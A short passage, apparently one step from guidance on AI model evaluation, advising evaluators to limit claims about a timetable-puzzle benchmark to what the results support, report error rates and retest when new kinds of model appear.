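5. **Limit the claim to what the results support.** If nobody has collected outside scores, the evaluator can say only that the model solved 80% of these timetable puzzles at these settings. If the test put 85% of new pairs of models in the right order, the evaluator can recommend it for choosing between similar models for this job, and should report the error rate. The evaluator should repeat the check when new kinds of model appear, and test models that have trained on the generator separately.
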